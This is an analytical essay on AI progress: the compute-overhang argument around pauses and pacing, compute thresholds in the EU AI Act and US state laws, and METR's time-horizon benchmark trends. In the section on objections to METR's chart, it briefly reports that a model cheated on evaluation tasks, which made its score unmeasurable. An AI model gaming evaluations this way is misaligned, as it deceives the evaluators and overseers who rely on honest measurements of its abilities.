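According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought a larger overhang would leave people less time to respond and give small, less careful projects a better chance. He concluded that faster hardware progress was probably bad, which is a reason to slow hardware progress rather than to speed up AI development.

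Altman reversed the advice in February 2023. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he argued that a gradual transition to AGI would be safer than a sudden one. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come soon and have a slow "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. An early AGI seemed more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang".

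Bostrom and Altman worried about the same gap between available hardware and the software to exploit it. Bostrom asked whether chips should improve more slowly, while Altman assumed they would keep improving and asked when AGI should arrive.

Some readers of the forum post thought Altman had the argument backwards. One pointed out that if AGI came very soon, developers would not yet have spent as much on computation as they could, so the overhang would be large. The record for training compute rose nearly fiftyfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. But most of the chips behind that increase did not exist in 2023, and the industry needed years to make them. An AGI built in 2023 could have grown a great deal, but not overnight, which is roughly what Altman meant.

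### The case against a pause

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Opponents of a pause could now use the overhang argument against a specific proposal:

1. Chips keep improving and accumulating whether or not anyone trains frontier models.
2. A pause prevents developers from using the extra computing power for training.
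3. When the pause ends, developers quickly reach the level that the old trend would have reached by then.
4. A jump of that kind is more dangerous than gradual progress.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) explains that a sudden jump after a delay would be dangerous because it would give safety researchers less time to work with the newest models and society less time to get used to each level of ability before the next one appeared.

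### A two-year pause in numbers

Suppose training compute has been growing fivefold a year and developers then pause for two years. Without the pause, the largest run would have become 25 times bigger. The size of any jump afterwards depends on how much of that growth developers can recover.

- **Full catch-up.** Chips, budgets and data centres grow as if nothing had happened, and the first new run is 25 times the size of the last one.
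- **Partial catch-up.** Developers recover half of the missed doublings, so the first new run is five times bigger.
- **Slower chip investment.** Budgets for the largest runs stay flat. Performance per dollar improves at half its usual logarithmic rate, or about 1.22-fold a year instead of 1.49-fold, and the first new run is 1.5 times bigger.

In each case, growth then returns to fivefold a year. Suppose also that researchers could learn what to expect from a model with 10 times today's compute, and that a model with 100 times today's compute would be dangerous. The table counts months from the start of the pause.

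| Case | First run after the pause | 10-fold level | 100-fold level | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | | 17 | 34 | 17 |
| Full catch-up | 25-fold | 24 | 34 | 10 |
| Partial catch-up | 5-fold | 29 | 46 | 17 |
| Slower chip investment | 1.5-fold | 38 | 55 | 17 |

With full catch-up, the pause is harmful by this measure because the dangerous model arrives on the same date and researchers have seven fewer months to study its predecessors. If danger began at 20 times today's compute, the pause would delay the dangerous model by less than two months, but the first run afterward would skip the warning stage.

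With partial catch-up, the dangerous model arrives a year later and researchers lose none of their 17 months. If chip investment also slows, they gain 21 months. The overhang argument therefore holds only if developers quickly recover nearly all the lost growth.

These figures leave out algorithmic progress. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year during the pause, they would multiply the effective compute of the first new run by nine, to 225-fold, 45-fold or 13-fold. Even the pause with slower chip investment would then end in a considerable jump.

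### Would developers catch up?

AI Impacts objects that a pause should slow chip progress, since AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for Google's TPUs. This objection is stronger now than it was in 2023, because AI investment has since approached $1 trillion a year. But a ban on large training runs would leave the demand from customers who use existing models. How much chip investment fell would depend on how much of the industry's computation goes into research and whether investors expected the pause to end.

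A pause might also slow the discovery of better algorithms, since some good ideas can be shown to work only in large models. But *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor and prevent than access to chips. If that research continues, any computing power that escapes the restrictions becomes steadily more useful. The ninefold gain is therefore too high for a pause that stops most experiments, but may be about right for one that only limits the size of training runs.

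Funding would also limit the jump. Investors prefer to see the returns on each step before they pay for the next, and funding a run 25 times larger would mean skipping the steps in between. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster alone cost nearly $10 billion, so overestimating the returns would be very expensive.

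Full catch-up also assumes that governments lift the restrictions completely. AI Impacts thinks this is rare, because the coalition that won a ban is usually still around when the ban is due to expire. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA. The Asilomar conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines the following year, and the rules are still tighter than they were before it. A government able to enforce a pause could likewise limit how fast training resumed. If it held growth to fivefold a year from the old level, there would be no jump, and every later model would arrive two years late.

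The OpenAI statement that contained Altman's overhang argument had also proposed that the most advanced projects might one day agree to limit the growth of training compute. Such a limit would leave chips unused too, so Altman evidently did not think the risk of an overhang ruled out every kind of slowdown.

### The search for precedents

AI Impacts looked for the same pattern in other technologies and reported not finding it. The researcher examined several hundred graphs, drawn from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries on costs and production. A match required a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, and then rapid growth back towards the trend, driven by better inputs.

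The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very fast for two years, though not quite to the old trend line, before progress stopped again. Few people had much money to spend on fast cars, and AI Impacts suggests someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

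Optical cables fit the expected curve better, but the pause had a technical cause. Moving to the fourth generation took three changes at once, while most earlier transitions had needed only one. Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, was a better test of what happens when a ban ends completely. The researcher found no usable data on production costs, but people drank less after Prohibition than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

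The author later added a possible exception in a comment on the forum version of the post. Data on navy size seem to show an overhang for the United States between the world wars, and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. This may be the most relevant case, because treaties limited warship building in those years and the limits broke down as countries rearmed. If a pause on AI ended because one country broke the agreement, nobody would have the chance to manage the return to growth.

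The search is only moderate evidence against a jump, because few of the technologies in the several hundred graphs were temporarily banned while their main input kept improving. A reader of AI Impacts' post also objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by computation, which gets cheaper anyway. AI Impacts concluded that an overhang was plausible and worth worrying about, but that progress was more likely to resume at the old rate or a slower one.

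The search would have excluded one jump in AI's own history because no outside event caused the delay before it. Training compute for OpenAI's language models grew about 18,000-fold between GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-3 in 2020, once the company decided that larger models were worth paying for. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how the World Wide Web also spread quickly because homes and offices already had computers and modems.

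The leap to GPT-3 was possible because the hardware existed and the training run was cheap by today's standards. Nobody could make a similar leap now, because demand for chips exceeds supply and little computing power sits idle. A pause would have to create an overhang of unused computing power before such a leap could happen.

### Altman's chips

In February 2024 news outlets reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's production of AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* contrasted this plan with his argument from the year before that AGI is safer when less computing power is available for it to expand into. If that is right, making far more chips increases the danger. The essay's author later added a note that the essay had aged well, because OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

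One reader defended Altman by arguing that the essay had misunderstood takeoff speeds. A slow takeoff starts earlier than a fast one, because progress builds up over a longer period. On this view, more chips could make the gradual build-up start sooner without making it steeper. Chips that developers use as soon as they arrive do not pile up unused.

This defence works if an overhang means computing power that developers could have used for training but did not. It fails under the older meaning, which covers any chips that could run human-level AI once the software exists. The software's owners can move chips from other work to running copies of it, so a world with more chips can run more copies, even if those chips were already in use. Altman's sentence does not make clear which kind of overhang he meant, but he said he was worried about a fast takeoff, and both kinds would contribute to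 one.

Several readers in 2023 already suspected that the argument was a justification for what OpenAI wanted to do anyway. Another reader replied that OpenAI had delayed the release of GPT-4 partly to avoid speeding up the field, so a preference for early AGI did not seem to be guiding its decisions. If so, OpenAI's strategy did not depend on the overhang argument. Alexander was also sceptical of the statement as a whole, and in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* he compared it to one from an oil company that has no plans to stop pumping oil but promises to do an amazing job on climate change at some point in the future.

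Altman's conduct suggests that he gave the overhang little weight when it counted against something OpenAI wanted, but does not show that the argument is wrong.

### Pausing and pacing in 2026

By 2026 much of the debate had moved from stopping AI development to controlling its speed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling that speed. In September, Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had opposed the idea two days earlier.

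The overhang argument has helped make "pacing" sound better than "pausing". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it from a worse position, and compares pacing to flattening a curve. But overhangs are no longer the main argument against restraint. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, lists them among the ways restraint could backfire, after his main worries about concentrated power and losing ground to authoritarian states. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes his three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely.

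Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would have developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. His proposal answers the overhang argument because he puts a high value on the time gained and does not assume that a pause must lead to a burst of rapid development.

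In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies keep their chips running but publish audited figures on how they use their computing power, then move most of it from research on more capable models to serving customers and studying safety. In their example, capabilities research starts with 64 per cent of the computing power. They estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they consider too short unless governments use the year to set up something more durable.

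Their plan avoids idle chips but does not remove the overhang. Companies would keep earning money and adding to their stock of chips, which they could switch back to research much faster than anyone could build a new data centre. In the two-year example, this would bring the outcome closer to full catch-up than a pause that also cut chip investment. The public would at least have had an extra year to get used to existing models.

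Parrack (2026), who supports pacing, sees a large stock of chips as an advantage. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* argues that the real American lead over China lies in having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than in a few months of research. As AI takes over more of the work, computing power increasingly substitutes for researchers, so the United States could slow down without giving up its main advantage. If a rival did pull ahead, those chips would also help American developers catch up quickly.

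## Compute thresholds in laws and company policies

Any plan to slow or supervise AI development needs something that a government can measure, and most rules so far use training compute. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law or company policy imposes duties on the developer. The threshold is usually fixed, while the record for training compute, the efficiency of algorithms and the number of large models all keep rising.

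### Why lawmakers chose compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the case at length. The lead author, Girish Sastry, had also worked on OpenAI's addendum about the history of training compute. The paper argues that developers need data, algorithms and compute, and that compute is the easiest of these to govern because of four properties:

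- **Detectability.** A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, so it needs a large building, heavy cooling and permission to connect to the grid.
- **Excludability.** The owner of a chip can stop other people from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict a method of encryption.
- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Comparing the talent of two research teams is much harder.
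- **Few suppliers.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

These properties mainly concern hardware. A threshold for models also requires that developers know a model's total early enough for a regulator to act. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, give a simple formula for this:

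training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training compute can be estimated by multiplying 6 FLOP by the number of training tokens and the number of active parameters, which are the ones a model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 6 per cent below a detailed calculation.

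A developer knows both inputs to the compute calculation before training starts, but can't test what the model can do until the model exists. Erben and colleagues recommend that the developer notify the regulator once it has committed the chips, typically three to four weeks before training begins.

Sastry and colleagues also argue that regulators should not wait until people start using a model. Thieves could steal a copy, or the developer could publish it, and running one copy takes too little computing power for anyone to notice.

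### The trends inside a fixed number

A lawmaker who writes 10^25 or 10^26 into a rule relies on three assumptions about trends:

- Models that use more compute are more dangerous.
- The record for training compute grows at a known rate, so the number will be neither out of reach nor far behind the frontier while the rule is in force.
- Few enough models will exceed the number for regulators to examine each one.

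The growth rate determines how long a number stays useful. At fivefold growth a year, the record rises tenfold in

log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months

OpenAI released GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, in March 2023. GPT-4 used twice that amount, so the trend implied that a model would pass 10^26 about a year later. xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI puts above 10^26, in February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4.

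| Date | Largest known training run | 10^25 as a share of it | 10^26 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 48% | Not yet reached |
| July 2025 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 2% | 20% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10^27 | 1% | 10% |
| February 2028, at fivefold growth | 10^28 | 0.1% | 1% |

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. If they improve threefold a year, matching the performance of a 10^26 model three years later takes

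10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The three-year figure is below both thresholds. By the same arithmetic, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with less than 10^25 FLOP by about November 2023, a month before European negotiators agreed on the AI Act. These estimates are sensitive to the assumed yearly gain. At the 2.1-fold gain implied by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for large models, the three-year figure is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold.

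Lawmakers have to decide what a compute threshold is for. A threshold meant to cover only frontier models should rise about fivefold a year, while one meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability should fall about threefold a year. If both started at 10^26 operations, they would differ by a factor of more than 3,000 after three years.

### The rules and their status

| Rule | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
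|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for companies above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Closely follows California's | In force from January 2027 |
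| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 | Each fourfold rise in effective compute | Revised since |

President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 operations, including planned ones, and to share the results of safety tests. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Such a cluster would take about 39 days to reach 10^26 operations at 30 per cent of its maximum speed. Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that no publicly known model had reached 10^26, though one appeared to exceed the order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, a month before Grok 3 came out.

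Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the provider has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office after learning that a model will pass the threshold, and can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide what counts as a general-purpose model.

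Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The threshold now has financial consequences it lacked when legislators chose it.

California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's legislature originally defined large developers by a combination of 10^26 operations and a compute cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced this test with one based on revenue, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE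 Act*.

Both laws face opposition from the federal government. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an order President Trump signed that December directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training runs, and at least every three months. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and a fourfold rise takes about six months. The compute trigger keeps pace with the frontier because it is relative to the last model tested. If growth slows, it triggers tests less often.

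Effective compute is hard to measure, and efficiency estimates vary widely. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the time limit to six months' worth of improvements made after initial training. It said the earlier three-month limit had left its teams too little time for thorough testing. A third version of its policy, in February 2026, centred on regular risk reports.

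### How many models qualify

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP in three scenarios. In the median scenario, record training compute grows 4.6-fold a year and the largest training cluster costs $200 billion in 2030. Spending levels off at $30 billion in the conservative scenario and reaches $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

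| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By the start of 2030 | Models released in 2030 with over a tenth of the record's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | 56 |

Since mid-2025, the record for training compute has grown more slowly than the median scenario assumed, which makes the lower projected counts more likely. But the projections leave out many models that a regulator would see. Epoch AI counts all the versions a developer builds on one training run as one model, and excludes obscure or secret models. When it published the projections, it knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP but considered only 156 notable.

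The last column shows how much a moving threshold would help. In the median scenario, a regulator that covered only models within a factor of ten of the training compute record would have about 11 new models to examine in 2030, which a specialist office could manage. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would cover more than 200 models in total by then.

The number of models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 is already a problem. Erben and colleagues projected that number for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models across the three dates. That range is too wide to help the Commission much in deciding how many evaluators to hire. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

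Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A single increase would soon be outdated. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, 10^26 will be as far behind the record in February 2028 as 10^25 was in September 2026.

### What a count of training operations misses

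A model can also become more capable through further training that uses too little compute to push it over a threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. DeepSeek then turned it into R1, a reasoning model, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and receiving rewards for good answers. R1 rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time on several mathematics and programming tests, and the extra training was too small to bring the total near the threshold.

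Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would become ineffective if developers kept reusing old models and improving them with little compute, and that lowering the thresholds would cover many harmless models. They saw no sign in 2025 that this had happened at the frontier. The EU counts cumulative compute, so a large round of reinforcement learning adds to a model's total, but methods that use little compute can still improve a model without pushing it over the threshold.

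A threshold on training compute also doesn't count the extra computation that reasoning models use for each answer. Erben and colleagues reply that whoever deploys a model chooses how much of it to use, so it falls outside a rule for developers. This is only partly convincing, because developers train reasoning models specifically to use the extra computation. A model's capability when given a lot of computation is a property of the model, and a regulator worried about misuse would want to know it.

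Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes it unclear whose computation to count. The developer may generate a hundred answers and keep only the best, so the compute behind each example varies enormously. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, draws on 17 models, and many of their developers never disclosed how much compute they used. Erben and colleagues prefer not to count the compute used to generate general-purpose synthetic data. Their rule is practical, but it means that a small model could gain abilities from a model far above the threshold while its own count stays well below.

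Measuring training compute is a smaller difficulty. Estimates based on hardware and on the model's design can differ by a factor of two, which corresponds to about five months of growth in the compute used to train frontier models. Deliberate under-reporting is a greater risk. A regulator can compare the two estimates or ask cloud companies for their records, but the European Commission has little power to demand records from outside Europe, where about three-quarters of data centres are located.

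Erben and colleagues also respond to the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that the link between compute and ability was becoming less predictable and that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 had a clear scientific basis. They largely accept the second point and propose setting the threshold according to how many models a regulator can examine, which makes it an administrative limit rather than an estimate of where danger begins.

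### Thresholds as a first filter

Most defenders of thresholds agree that compute is a rough guide. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and says compute should not settle high-stakes decisions, such as whether a company may release a model. The paper supports the US order and the EU Act because they use compute mainly to pick out models for closer examination.

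The EU AI Act has remedies for when a compute threshold catches a harmless model or misses a dangerous one. The provider of a harmless model above the threshold can contest its classification. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold on other grounds, including after an alert from its scientific panel, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. It could use this power on a successor to R1, for example. But the panel would first have to notice the model, and the main attraction of a compute threshold was that regulators would hear about models before developers finished training them.

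The Act also requires the Commission to update the threshold as needed to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Commission can change it without a new law, so the delay shows that a revision clause alone cannot keep a threshold current.

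A threshold based on cost adjusts automatically as chips improve, but too slowly to keep up with the largest training runs. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so New York's original $100 million threshold corresponded to roughly 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The same money buys about 1.49 times as much computation each year, while the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold.

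Revenue tests limit the number of companies a regulator must supervise, even if each company releases many models above 10^26 training operations. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up with billions from investors and no customers could train a frontier model and avoid the heavier duties in California and New York.

### Do the rules still need the trend to hold?

No known model had reached the main threshold in the 2023 US order when it was issued, so its rule for general-purpose models would have applied to nobody if training compute had stopped growing at GPT-4. The order's forecast of continued growth was sound. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that compute for the largest models was doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown 64-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, but it actually grew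 about 48-fold.

Training compute has kept growing, so the EU's threshold now covers models that are no longer near the frontier. A slowdown would make the Commission's task easier by reducing the number of new models that qualify. Without one, the threshold needs regular updates, which it has not had so far.

In California and New York, the compute threshold will gradually stop distinguishing AI developers from other large companies. At the prices above, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024. If chips keep improving 1.49-fold a year, it will cost about $6 million in 2030, which almost any company with $500 million in revenue could afford. Which companies have the heavier duties would then depend on their revenue, unless legislators raise the threshold. California's law provides for yearly recommendations on whether to change its definitions.

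These rules depend more on the link between compute and danger than on any growth rate. Legislators can adjust a threshold if compute grows faster or slower than expected, but no threshold would work if the most dangerous models were often small. CNAS called compute a promising basis for regulation "if current trends continue". It expected the cost of reaching a given level of capability to fall about a thousandfold in five years, so it advised governments to also adopt rules about the models themselves. DeepSeek's R1 suggests that the link can weaken, although the largest developers still use far more compute for their best models than DeepSeek did. Until that changes, regulators can use a threshold near the frontier to decide which models to examine first, but they also need to test what each model can do.

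## Trends in what models can do

A trend in training compute supports an argument about danger only if more compute makes models more capable. Advocates who measure performance directly and extend that trend do not need this premise, the third of the five set out at the start, because they are already extrapolating capability.

The argument instead relies on a new premise, that the test represents real work. A model could double its score on programming puzzles without becoming more useful to anyone who runs a laboratory. The premise that growth will continue still depends partly on compute, even though compute is no longer on the chart.

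### Timing people to measure machines

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produced the best-known chart of this kind in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds. Converting data files from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

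Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task is the average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean), although the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks. Each AI model then tried every task about eight times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

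Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50 per cent, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. For OpenAI's o3, h was about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter. If the factor for o3 is taken as five, the model would succeed at 80 per cent of 22-minute tasks, half of 110-minute tasks and 20 per cent of nine-hour tasks.

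The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person.

The horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240) between GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues trusted this rate more than any single model's horizon, because choosing tasks that were unusually easy for machines would raise every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. They extrapolated the trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), with a central estimate of mid-2029. They noted that progress since 2024 looked faster, which could bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026.

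### From minutes to a working week

Newer models' time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month doubling trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), a revision using 228 tasks, kept the long-run doubling time at 196 days but put it at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she predicted the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and that by March she thought this much too low. In November METR published a new set of tasks, many of them far longer than the earlier ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

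| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
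| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about 40 hours | | Faisal |

At the original rate, o3's 110 minutes would have grown to only about ten hours by September 2026, a quarter of the reported figure. Extended from Claude Opus 4.5, the three rates in the January revision give roughly 15, 24 and 50 hours, so the fastest came closest. The steep stretch of METR's line has lasted so far, unlike OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for compute, which also came from a short, steep stretch of data but stopped holding almost immediately.

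### Objections to the chart

METR's results depend partly on which tasks it chose. When it revised the set in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. Only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human completion times. METR acknowledged that the trend was "somewhat sensitive to task composition". Its main reply is an analysis of nine benchmarks in other fields, such as mathematics, computer use and self-driving, which found broadly similar rates of growth, though the horizons themselves differed widely.

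Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models crossed that range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the apparent acceleration after 2023 may be an artefact. This cannot explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has all been above 30 minutes.

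Measurement became harder in 2026 because METR had few tasks long enough to test the most capable models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and in May METR warned that figures above that length were unreliable. In June it could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Statistical choices also mattered more near the top of the measurable range. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but hardly changed those of older models. The longer tasks added in November were meant to extend the measurable range.

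The most serious objection is that real work is messier than the tests. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge of past work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones. The people in the comparison were also new to each task. On a few real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so a "two-hour" task might take someone familiar with the work between 7 and 24 minutes.

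In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Two other METR studies support this caution. In a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools. In a survey of 349 technical workers a year later, the typical respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, though METR doubted that the gain was that large.

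The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added work that requires judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models most easily on work that a computer can check, so the chart may track the kind of work that AI improves at fastest.

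### How far real work lags behind

Two days before that update, OpenAI, the company behind GPT-6 Astra, released data on its own researchers' use of agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours and failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. A success rate near half on those research tasks implies a horizon of about two to four hours, a tenth or less of the working week in METR's tests.

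In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a much larger gap at 80 per cent success. He compares company data with a projected horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. The projection is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put those internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

Part of this gap comes from the projection, which converts scores on a different index into time horizons. If GPT-6 Astra's working week is a horizon at 50 per cent success, METR's usual ratio puts its 80 per cent horizon near eight hours, or 40 times OpenAI's figure. Naam's critics also pointed out that some real tasks are impossible, and a few of these can greatly shorten an 80 per cent horizon. If 15 per cent of tasks are impossible, a model must succeed at 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. On the curve used above for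 o3, that requires tasks 25 times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, instead of five times shorter.

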